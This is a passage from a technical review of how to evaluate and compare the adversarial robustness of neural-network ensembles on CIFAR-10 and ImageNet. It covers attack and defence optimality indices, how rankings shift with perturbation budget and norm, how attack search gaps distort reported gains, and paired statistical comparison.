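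Running the whole pool on every new defence would be slow, so a program built smaller attack suites of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. It started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack offered the largest improvement per added pass. The suites were chosen using 17 of the models and tested on the other 13.

The measure of improvement starts from the area under an attack's curve,

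area(a) = ∫ R_a(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε₀

where R_a is the accuracy measured with attack a and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the attack frontier reaches zero. A stronger attack leaves a smaller area. The attack optimality index is

AOI = ( R(0)·ε₀ − area(a) ) / ( R(0)·ε₀ − area(frontier) )

R(0)·ε₀ would be the area under the curve if attacks never lowered accuracy. The index is therefore the area that one attack removes divided by the area that the whole pool removes, and it equals 1 if the attack matches the frontier everywhere.

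On the 13 unseen models, the 12,000-pass suite had a mean index of 99.57% for L∞, compared with 99.29% for the 4,000-pass suite. The larger suite did at least as well as AutoAttack on ten of the 13 models for L∞, 12 for L2 and all 13 for L1. AutoAttack returns no distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines, which may have slightly distorted the area under its curve. At the standard L∞ budgets, their suite matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13 models, and AutoAttack's accuracies were 0.2 points lower on average, so the new suites offer no advantage to a tester who needs only accuracy at the standard L∞ budget.

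How much more compute a whole curve takes than AutoAttack depends on the model. AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it finds an error, so one L∞ run took between 192 and 6,691 passes on the unseen models. A whole curve takes 12,000 passes, which is less than two AutoAttack runs on the most robust models but about 60 times as many passes as a single run on a very weak one.

A second index ranks the defences. For each image, take the largest distance that the suite finds on any model in the comparison. The curve of these distances is the defence frontier, which is what a model would achieve if it were as robust on every image as the best model for that image. The defence optimality index is

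DOI = area(defence) / area(defence frontier)

with both areas running up to the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero.

### How much the order changes

Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking at ten budgets. For L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places across the range. For L∞ on ImageNet, all ten moved by at least two. Some of these moves may be due to chance, because the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 images can reach 1.6 points, and models with similar accuracy easily swap places.

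The largest reversals in ranking are not due to chance. On CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at the standard L2 budget of 0.5, a network trained against L∞ attacks kept 71.1% accuracy, about 12 points more than the 58.9% of a network trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. Their accuracy curves cross at a larger budget, and over the whole range the second network is slightly ahead, with a defence index of 60.4% against 59.5%.

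On ImageNet, one L∞ pair changed order only beyond the standard budget of 4/255. The leader was 8.7 points ahead at that budget but only 0.9 on the index. Scionis and colleagues observed no other such L∞ pair, so most L∞ reordering probably happens below the standard budget.

The choice of norm mattered even more. The CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first for L∞ came 16th of 20 for L2. A defence trained against L1 attacks ranked first for L1 and third for L2, but 16th for L∞. A tester who plots a curve instead of choosing one budget still has to choose a norm.

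### What an average over budgets hides

The area under a complete curve equals the average distance, because each image adds 1/n to the curve's height until the budget reaches its distance r, and so adds r/n to the area. The distances for ensembles A and B both sum to 0.069, so each has an area of 0.069/5 = 0.0138. If the distances above are listed in the same image order, the defence frontier has distances of 0.009, 0.012, 0.014, 0.018 and 0.035 and an area of 0.0176. Each ensemble therefore has 78% of the frontier's area, although B's robust accuracy is 20 points higher at a budget of 0.01 and A's is 20 points higher at 0.02.

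Scionis and colleagues warn that the area doesn't show whether a defence is stronger at small budgets or large ones. The area also gives the most weight to the images that are hardest to attack. One image, with a distance of 0.035, accounts for half of A's area. An average over all budgets may therefore depend heavily on changes that are too large to be of interest or that alter the true class.

The tester could stop the integral at the largest meaningful budget. With a limit of 0.02, B's area is still 0.0138 but A's falls to 0.0108, which puts B ahead. The result then depends on the limit, so the tester still has to choose a budget.

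A high attack index can conceal a large error as well. Take a made-up model with 90% accuracy on unaltered images, a frontier that reaches zero at 0.2, and an area of 0.03 under that frontier. Suppose that an attack overstates accuracy by 10 points between ε = 0.005 and 0.015 and is exact everywhere else. The error adds only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the area, and the index is

(0.18 − 0.031) / (0.18 − 0.03) ≈ 99.3%

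An index above 99% is good evidence that an attack comes close to the pool's best result on average, but the tester still has to compare the curves to see how it does at a particular budget. At a budget of 0.01, AutoAttack overstated the accuracy of eight-member GAL by 10 points.

The defence index also depends on which other models are in the comparison. If a third ensemble had a distance of 0.022 on every image, the defence frontier would rise and the scores of A and B would both fall from 78% to 56%. Their order would stay the same, because the index divides every model's area by the same number. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed set of models so that researchers can score new defences against a common frontier.

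### Dropping a candidate early

The nested suites let a tester save computation. Suppose the tester has measured an established defence with 12,000 passes and wants to compare a new candidate with it. Scionis and colleagues propose attacking the candidate with 4,000 passes first. More passes can only lower the candidate's curve, so if it already lies below the established defence's curve at every budget, the tester can drop the candidate and skip the remaining 8,000 passes.

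In an L∞ example on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the candidate kept 36.0% accuracy under the 4,000-pass suite, while the established defence kept 66.7% under 12,000 passes. The candidate's accuracy was lower across the whole range of budgets.

The rule settles the comparison at those efforts, but it doesn't prove that the candidate is less robust, because the established defence's curve is also only an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it further. For example, when Yu and colleagues re-tested DVERGE combined with adversarial training, voting looked far more robust than averaging under a general attack, but averaging did better under MORA. A tester who relied on the general attack would have dropped averaging.

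A certificate can make the rejection final, as in the comparison of DVERGE with the smoothed ensemble, but only if the candidate's measured accuracy is below the established defence's certified accuracy at every budget. Without a certificate, the rule is safest when the gap is wide and researchers have already attacked the established defence with methods designed for it.

### Why the results may not carry over to ensembles

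None of the 30 models appears to be an ensemble of separately trained networks. *Adversarial Frontiers* identifies each model by the norm used in its adversarial training and the paper that introduced it, and none of those papers' titles indicates that its model is an ensemble. This is not certain, because *Adversarial Frontiers* doesn't list all the architectures.

The attack pool contains only white-box gradient attacks. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks cannot faithfully evaluate defences with misleading gradients or non-differentiable parts. Many ensembles have these problems because of their combining rules. The attack frontier has the same weakness, because it is only the best result in the pool. If every attack follows the same misleading gradient, all of them can score close to 100% and still miss most of the errors.

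The method could work for ensembles because it needs only a distance for each image, which can come from any attack. A tester could turn MORA into a minimum-norm attack with a binary search over budgets and add it to the pool, along with attacks on single members. This would take considerable computation, since a 12,000-pass suite on an eight-member ensemble requires 96,000 passes through individual members per image.

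### Accuracy against effort

Dong and colleagues plotted a second kind of curve, with the budget fixed and the attack's effort increasing. They applied 15 attacks to eight defences on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, and measured effort, which they call "attack strength", in iterations or queries. They argue that a defence whose accuracy reaches zero after 100 iterations of an attack is more resistant to it than one that reaches zero after ten.

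That difference matters little for security, since an attacker can easily run more iterations. An effort curve is more useful for checking whether the attack has converged. Dong and colleagues also found that which of two defences is more robust can change with the number of iterations, so stopping an attack early may lead to the wrong ranking.

One of their CIFAR-10 defences was an ADP ensemble of three ResNet-110 networks. These are some of its L∞ results, next to those of a single network adversarially trained with PGD:

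| Attack | ADP, median distance found | ADP, accuracy at 8/255 | Single network, accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 0.037 | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| BIM, which is PGD without a random start | 0.008 | 12.2% | 48.3% |
| NATTACK, which sees only the model's scores | 0.005 | 2.4% | 48.6% |

The ensemble and the single network had the same accuracy under FGSM, but under BIM the ensemble's accuracy was 36 points lower than the single network's. NATTACK reduced the ensemble's accuracy more than BIM did, even without access to the gradients, so BIM must have failed to find adversarial examples for at least 9.8% of the images. The single network's accuracy under BIM and NATTACK differed by at most 0.3 points.

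Dong and colleagues used 20 iterations of BIM at every budget for their white-box curves. ADP's curve under BIM is therefore too high at 8/255 and probably at smaller budgets too, and testing more budgets would not correct it. Measured accuracy depends on both the perturbation budget and the attack effort, and a curve plotted against one holds the other fixed. A tester can show the effect of both by drawing the budget curve twice, with several times as much effort the second time. If the curves differ at a budget, the search has not converged there, but it may still be stuck even if they coincide.

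### The case for one fixed budget

A single fixed budget still has advantages. It takes only one run of an attack suite, and RobustBench can compare hundreds of models because it tests them all at the same limit. It also makes it harder to select favourable results after the fact. Without a required budget such as 8/255, a designer can measure accuracy at 20 budgets and build a paper around the one where the new defence leads. Averaging over budgets only partly removes this freedom, because the designer can still choose the range.

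A tester can combine the two approaches by choosing the main budget and the range of budgets before running any attack, then publishing the full curve beside the main result. Publishing the distance found for each image would be better still, because other researchers could then calculate the accuracy at any budget and replace a distance whenever they found a smaller change that causes an error.

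The main perturbation budget has to suit the defences. The conventional 8/255 distinguishes well between adversarially trained networks but is too large for ensembles trained only for diversity.

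## Stating how much one ensemble gains over another

People who propose a defence usually report its gain, which is the robust accuracy of the new ensemble minus that of a baseline. Each measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, but the difference between two upper bounds isn't a bound on the true gain. A weak attack can therefore make the gain look larger or smaller than it is.

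### The error in a measured gain

Write R(ε) for true robust accuracy, R_A(ε) for the accuracy measured with attack A, and s_A(ε) = R_A(ε) − R(ε) for the search gap. The measured gain is

G_A(ε) = R_A(ε, new) − R_A(ε, base)

Replacing each measured accuracy with the true one plus its search gap gives

G_A(ε) = [ R(ε, new) − R(ε, base) ] + [ s_A(ε, new) − s_A(ε, base) ]

The first bracket is the true gain and the second is the error. The measured gain is too large if the attack misses more harmful changes on the new model than on the baseline, and too small if it misses more on the baseline. If the two search gaps are equal, the measured gain is correct even though both accuracies are wrong.

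A search gap can't be negative or exceed the measured accuracy, so the true gain on the tested images lies between −R_A(ε, base) and R_A(ε, new). If an attack leaves the new model with 60% accuracy and the baseline with 50%, the true gain could be anywhere from −50 to +60 points.

### DVERGE and GAL at three budgets

The eight-member ensembles that Yu and colleagues attacked show errors in both directions. The table gives DVERGE's accuracy minus GAL's, in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies Yu and colleagues published. Both ensembles average their members' probabilities.

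| Budget | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA, multi-target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 5.74 | 19.25 | 28.13 |
| ε = 0.02 | 15.91 | 14.27 | 13.97 |
| ε = 0.03 | 7.36 | 5.65 | 2.17 |

Going from PGD to MORA makes the gain almost five times as large at 0.01 and cuts it by more than two thirds at 0.03. Nobody knows the true search gaps, but the amount by which MORA lowered each accuracy is a minimum for the gap that the earlier attack had left. These minimums are also calculated:

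| Budget | DVERGE, PGD | GAL, PGD | DVERGE, AutoAttack | GAL, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 3.56 | 25.95 | 1.14 | 10.02 |
| ε = 0.02 | 9.72 | 7.78 | 6.04 | 5.74 |
| ε = 0.03 | 5.94 | 0.75 | 4.50 | 1.02 |

At ε = 0.01, PGD overstated GAL's accuracy by at least 25.95 points, because GAL's conflicting gradients misdirect general attacks, and DVERGE's by at least 3.56. PGD therefore understated DVERGE's gain over GAL by 22.39 points, giving 5.74 instead of 28.13. At ε = 0.03, GAL's accuracy under PGD was only 0.92%, so PGD could not have overstated it by more than that. DVERGE's accuracy was 8.28% under PGD and 5.94 points lower under MORA, so PGD overstated DVERGE's gain by 5.19 points.

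This happens whenever the baseline is close to zero. The baseline's search gap must then be very small, so nearly all of the remaining error favours the new model.

At ε = 0.02 the three gains lie within 2 points of each other, but PGD overstated the accuracy of both ensembles by at least 7 points. The gains are close because these errors nearly cancelled. A stable gain is therefore weak evidence that the attack has converged, and checking convergence requires looking at the two accuracies separately.

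The same caution applies to MORA. The accuracies it measures are closer to the true values than PGD's, but the difference between two ensembles' accuracies may not be. If a future attack lowered DVERGE's accuracy at 0.01 by another 20 points and left GAL's unchanged, the gain would fall to about 8 points, close to the gain measured with PGD.

Results under the other two combining rules also suggest a large gain at 0.01. With summed logits, the gain is 29.63 points under AutoAttack and 29.83 under MORA, so the two attacks agree when no softmax is applied between the members and the combined output. With votes, it is 25.94 points under MORA. PGD gives between 4 and 8 points under all three rules. The training methods and attacks are the same each time, so these results are not independent confirmations, but a gain of 25 to 30 points at this budget is much more plausible than one of 6.

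### Attack both models equally hard

Carlini and colleagues write that a comparison with an earlier defence should use its accuracy under the strongest attack on it. If its designers claimed 99% and later work reduced this to 80%, the baseline is 80%. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. A new ensemble that keeps 40% accuracy at ε = 0.01 would score about 8 points below the 48.4% originally reported for ADP, but 40 points above the 0% that Tramèr and colleagues found.

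Correcting the baseline is right, but if only the new model's designers have attacked it, its search gap may be much larger than the baseline's, which would inflate the gain. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying attacks that defeated similar defences. Both models should face every attack, and an image should count as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Otherwise, each defence may do better against a different attack, which doesn't show which is more robust.

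A gain under one attack can even be a loss under another. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* applies its training method, iGAT, to several existing ensemble defences, including CLDL, which trains members to differ in both predictions and gradients. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, iGAT raised CLDL's accuracy from 18.47% to 18.78% under PGD but lowered it from 15.52% to 14.36% under AutoAttack. The PGD gain is small enough to be due to chance, but a paper that reported only PGD would still have listed it as an improvement.

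### Proving a gain

To prove that a new model is better by some amount, a researcher needs the lowest value its robust accuracy could have and the highest value the baseline's could have:

true gain ≥ certified accuracy of the new model − accuracy of the baseline under attack

Proving a minimum gain over a baseline requires a lower bound on the ensemble's robust accuracy, which only a certificate gives, and an upper bound on the baseline's, which only an attack gives. A certificate for the baseline would not give that upper bound, because images without a proof may still be robust.

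For example, the smoothed ensemble of Horváth and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 25.0%, and its true gain over eight-member DVERGE at 8/255 is at least 22.7 points, apart from sampling error. The certified accuracy was measured on 500 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.9 points, so chance can't plausibly explain a lead this large.

Attacks alone can still set an upper limit on a gain. At ε = 0.03, DVERGE's accuracy is at most 2.34%, so its true gain over any baseline on those images is at most 2.34 points. The 7.36-point gain measured with PGD therefore cannot be the true gain. At ε = 0.01, by the same reasoning, the true gain over GAL could be anywhere from −27 to +56 points, so the estimate of 28 points depends on trusting the attacks.

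### Points and percentages

At ε = 0.03, MORA left DVERGE with 2.34% accuracy and GAL with 0.17%. The absolute gain is 2.17 points. The relative result is that DVERGE withstood the attack on nearly 14 times as many images. Across the three budgets, the two measures move in opposite directions:

| Budget | DVERGE | GAL | Absolute gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 55.57% | 27.44% | 28.13 points | 2.0 |
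| ε = 0.02 | 16.94% | 2.97% | 13.97 points | 5.7 |
| ε = 0.03 | 2.34% | 0.17% | 2.17 points | 13.8 |

The absolute gain shows how much more protection DVERGE gives than GAL. Out of 10,000 images attacked at 0.03, DVERGE classifies 217 more correctly than GAL but still misclassifies 9,766. The ratio shows only how the attack's failure rates compare, at roughly once in 43 images against DVERGE and once in 590 against GAL. That may matter to someone studying why DVERGE works, but it shouldn't matter to someone deciding whether to deploy it, because the attack nearly always succeeds against both.

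Ratios are also fragile when the accuracy in the denominator is near zero. GAL's 0.17% corresponds to 17 correctly classified images. If a better attack broke ten of them, the ratio would jump from 14 to 33, while the absolute gain would change by only 0.1 points. If it broke all 17, the ratio would be undefined because the denominator would be zero.

A percentage gain over a low accuracy can also mislead when that accuracy is well above zero. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* states iGAT's gains as a share of the original accuracy. For ADP on CIFAR-10 under PGD, it reports a rise from 39.63% to 46.27%, which is 6.64 points, as +16.75%. For DVERGE on CIFAR-100 under a Carlini-Wagner attack, with a rule that takes the highest probability any member gives each class, it reports a rise of only 2.5 points as +16.34%. That attack used 1,000 images, so the gain is about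 25 images. In another entry, a gain of 0.51% is one image. Giving both accuracies removes the ambiguity, and a percentage then adds very little.

### What each baseline isolates

The same ensemble can show a gain of 50 points or 5, depending on the baseline it is compared with. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (*Strength in Numbers*, 2018) adversarially trained two networks as one ensemble and compared the pair with several alternatives. Under 500 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the pair kept 52% accuracy.

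| Baseline | Its accuracy | Gain of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| undefended pair of the same size | 2% | 50 points |
| one adversarially trained network | 44% | 8 points |
| one adversarially trained network with about as many weights as the pair | 47% | 5 points |
| two networks adversarially trained separately, then combined | 47% | 5 points |

Comparison with an undefended ensemble of the same size isolates the effect of the training method, because both ensembles have the same architecture and number of members. This is the usual baseline for diversity training and the easiest to beat. Comparison with a single network that uses the same total compute isolates the effect of splitting the computation among several members. Here the larger network alone recovers 3 of the 8 points. Comparison with the separately trained pair isolates the effect of joint training, which accounts for 5 points.

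The two 5-point gains are less certain than the 50-point gain because they are differences between rounded figures. Each ensemble also averages probabilities, which can hide errors from an attack in a way that a single network doesn't. Grefenstette and colleagues tested this on a jointly trained ensemble of four, which kept about 52% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and 49.7% under their strongest attack, which avoided the softmax by taking gradients from the members' logits. If the pair's accuracy fell by a similar amount and the larger network's did not, the pair's lead would shrink to under 3 points.

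The ensembles compared must also have the same number of members. In the results of Yu and colleagues at ε = 0.01 under MORA, eight-member DVERGE scores 28 points higher than eight-member GAL and 30 points higher than three-member DVERGE. Comparing eight-member DVERGE with three-member GAL would give a gain of 55 points, while comparing three-member DVERGE with eight-member GAL would give a loss of 2.

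The best available adversarially trained model is the hardest baseline to beat, and comparing an ensemble with it helps a user decide whether to adopt the defence at all. The comparison can't show how much of any difference comes from the defence, because the two models may also differ in architecture, training data and compute. Ensembles trained only for diversity do badly against this baseline. In DVERGE's tests, an ensemble of three adversarially trained networks kept 69.1% accuracy at ε = 0.01, more than eight-member DVERGE kept under any attack that Yu and colleagues tried.

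Ensembles trained with the same defence can differ greatly in robustness, so the defence's name is not enough to identify a baseline. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* reports 35.53% accuracy for eight-member ADP under AutoAttack at 8/255, but Yu and colleagues measured 0.00% at the slightly smaller budget of 0.03. The first ensemble classified 82% of unaltered images correctly and the second 93%, so the first had probably also been adversarially trained. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release the exact trained model they tested. In one large re-test, researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

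### Clean accuracy and inference cost

A gain in robust accuracy often comes with a loss of accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues point out that if attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

Suppose an attacker alters a share π of the inputs, and every error costs the same. A defence that gains g points under attack and loses c points on clean images makes fewer errors overall only if

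π > c / (c + g)

DVERGE's clean accuracy is 0.80 points below GAL's, so its overall accuracy is higher only when attackers alter enough of the inputs. The break-even share is 2.8% at ε = 0.01, where DVERGE gains 28.13 points under attack, and 27% at ε = 0.03, where it gains 2.17. The small loss of clean accuracy therefore hardly matters at ε = 0.01 but may decide which ensemble is better at ε = 0.03.

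Clean accuracy can also change how a negative result looks. Yu and colleagues attacked ensembles that combine DVERGE with adversarial training and concluded that adding members harms robustness. With averaged probabilities at ε = 0.03, accuracy under MORA fell from 42.65% with three members to 39.35% with eight. But clean accuracy rose from 83.78% to 86.69%, so the larger ensemble lost 3.3 points of robust accuracy and gained 2.9 points of clean accuracy. It also needs eight forward passes per image instead of three.

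### How much of the gain could be chance

When two models with about 50% accuracy are each tested on a different random set of 1,000 images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.58 points. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.58² + 1.58²), or about 2.2 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.4 points, to each side, so the interval around a 4-point gain would include zero.

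Testers normally attack both models on the same images, and this lets them do much better. Let b be the number of images that only the new model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the baseline gets right. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√( (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ) / √n

Suppose that, under attack, the new model classifies 500 of 1,000 images correctly and the baseline 460, and that 430 of these are the same images. Then only the new model is correct on b = 70 images, and only the baseline is correct on c = 30. The gain is 4 points with a standard error of 1.0, and the 95% interval runs from 2.1 to 5.9 points. Treating the same results as separate samples widens the interval to −0.4 to 8.4 points. Separate samples would have to be about five times as large to give an interval as narrow as the paired one.

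*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparison for tests of language models and explains that it helps when two models tend to find the same items hard. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same advice, and *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a public collection of tests that offers both calculations. The same arithmetic applies to attacked images. Pairing may help less when two ensembles are vulnerable on different images, which the counts b and c show directly.

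These intervals don't account for the search gap. At ε = 0.01, DVERGE's gain over GAL under PGD was 5.74 points on 10,000 images, with a 95% interval of about 4.4 to 7.1 even without pairing. Under MORA, the gain was 28.13 points. Testing more images with PGD would have narrowed the interval around 5.74 but not moved it toward 28.13.

They also don't cover variation from training. Another ensemble trained in the same way from a different random seed may be more or less robust. The 0.05-point variation that Yu and colleagues reported comes only from repeating the attacks on the same weights. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents an automated robustness tester, likewise reports uncertainty over five seeds that change the sampled data and the attack's starting points. A publication checklist reproduced in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) includes questions about which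 source of variation an error bar covers and whether it shows a standard deviation or a standard error. The paper's answer is that it has no error bars, only means over ten repetitions.

The random seed used in training can greatly change a network's certified accuracy. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed. Accuracy on unaltered images had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Certified accuracy at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers on certified robustness, whose largest gains ranged from 2 to 10 points, and found no confidence intervals in any of them.

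This comparison probably overstates the problem for defended models. Le and Cao used ordinary training, with no step to make the networks robust, and the variation was largest at a budget where certified accuracy was falling steeply. On a second dataset, photographs of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was 5 to 12 points. Even 5 points would exceed many published gains.

The remedy is to train each defence several times. If both defences' results have a standard deviation of s across k runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is s√(2/k). With s = 2 points and three runs each, this is 1.6 points. With so few runs, the margin of error has to be more than 1.96 standard errors, so a gain of 4 points would have a margin of about 4.5. Five runs each would reduce the margin to 2.9. Grefenstette et al. and DVERGE both used three runs, which is enough to establish a gain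 of 50 points but may not be enough for a gain of 5.

Picking the best run is not a reliable way to compare ensembles. Le and Cao split their test images in half and checked whether networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on the Mars images, where a seed that did well on the images used to choose it often did not do well on the rest.

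Choosing among many budgets and attacks has a similar effect. Seven budgets and three attacks give 21 comparisons. If these were independent and there were no true difference, the chance of at least one passing a 5% significance test would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. The comparisons share images, so they aren't independent and the real chance is lower, but still far above 5%. Testers can avoid this problem by fixing the main budget in advance. Otherwise, they can divide the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Auto-ART* does this for its own 21 comparisons, lowering the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0024.

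### A filled-in report

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones, and Scionis and colleagues measure an attack's effort by its forward and backward passes. The tables below follow both practices as far as possible with the results from Yu and colleagues. Each pair of figures gives DVERGE first and GAL second. Both ensembles have eight members, average their members' probabilities, and are evaluated on the CIFAR-10 test set.

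| Budget (L∞) | PGD | AutoAttack | MORA, multi-target | Strongest result per model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 59.13 / 53.39 | 56.71 / 37.46 | 55.57 / 27.44 | 55.57 / 27.44 | 28.13 |
| ε = 0.02 | 26.66 / 10.75 | 22.98 / 8.71 | 16.94 / 2.97 | 16.94 / 2.97 | 13.97 |
| ε = 0.03 | 8.28 / 0.92 | 6.84 / 1.19 | 2.34 / 0.17 | 2.34 / 0.17 | 2.17 |
| Most iterations per image | 500 | 4,900 as listed | 1,400 | | |

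MORA was the strongest attack on both models at every budget. Its 1,400 iterations require up to 11,200 forward and 11,200 backward passes through individual members. Counting an image as robust only if it withstands every attack could give slightly lower accuracy than MORA alone.

According to these figures, at ε = 0.01 this DVERGE ensemble kept 28 points more accuracy than this GAL ensemble under the strongest attack tried. Both use the same amount of compute at inference, and the DVERGE ensemble's clean accuracy is 0.8 points lower. The second table shows how reliable this comparison is.

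| Item | DVERGE | GAL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.65% | 92.45% |
| Member passes per prediction | 8 | 8 |
| Standard deviation over five attack runs | at most 0.05 points | at most 0.05 points |
| Variation between training runs | not reported | not reported |
| Accuracy falls as the budget grows | yes | yes |
| Accuracy reaches zero | no, 2.34% at the largest budget | nearly, 0.17% |
| Fitted attack beats the general ones | yes, at every budget | yes, at every budget |
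| Further fall from MORA's extra target classes at ε = 0.01 | 0.11 points | 1.27 points |
| Gradient-free attack scored separately | no, only within AutoAttack | no, only within AutoAttack |
| Examples made against single members | not reported | not reported |
| Certified accuracy | none | none |
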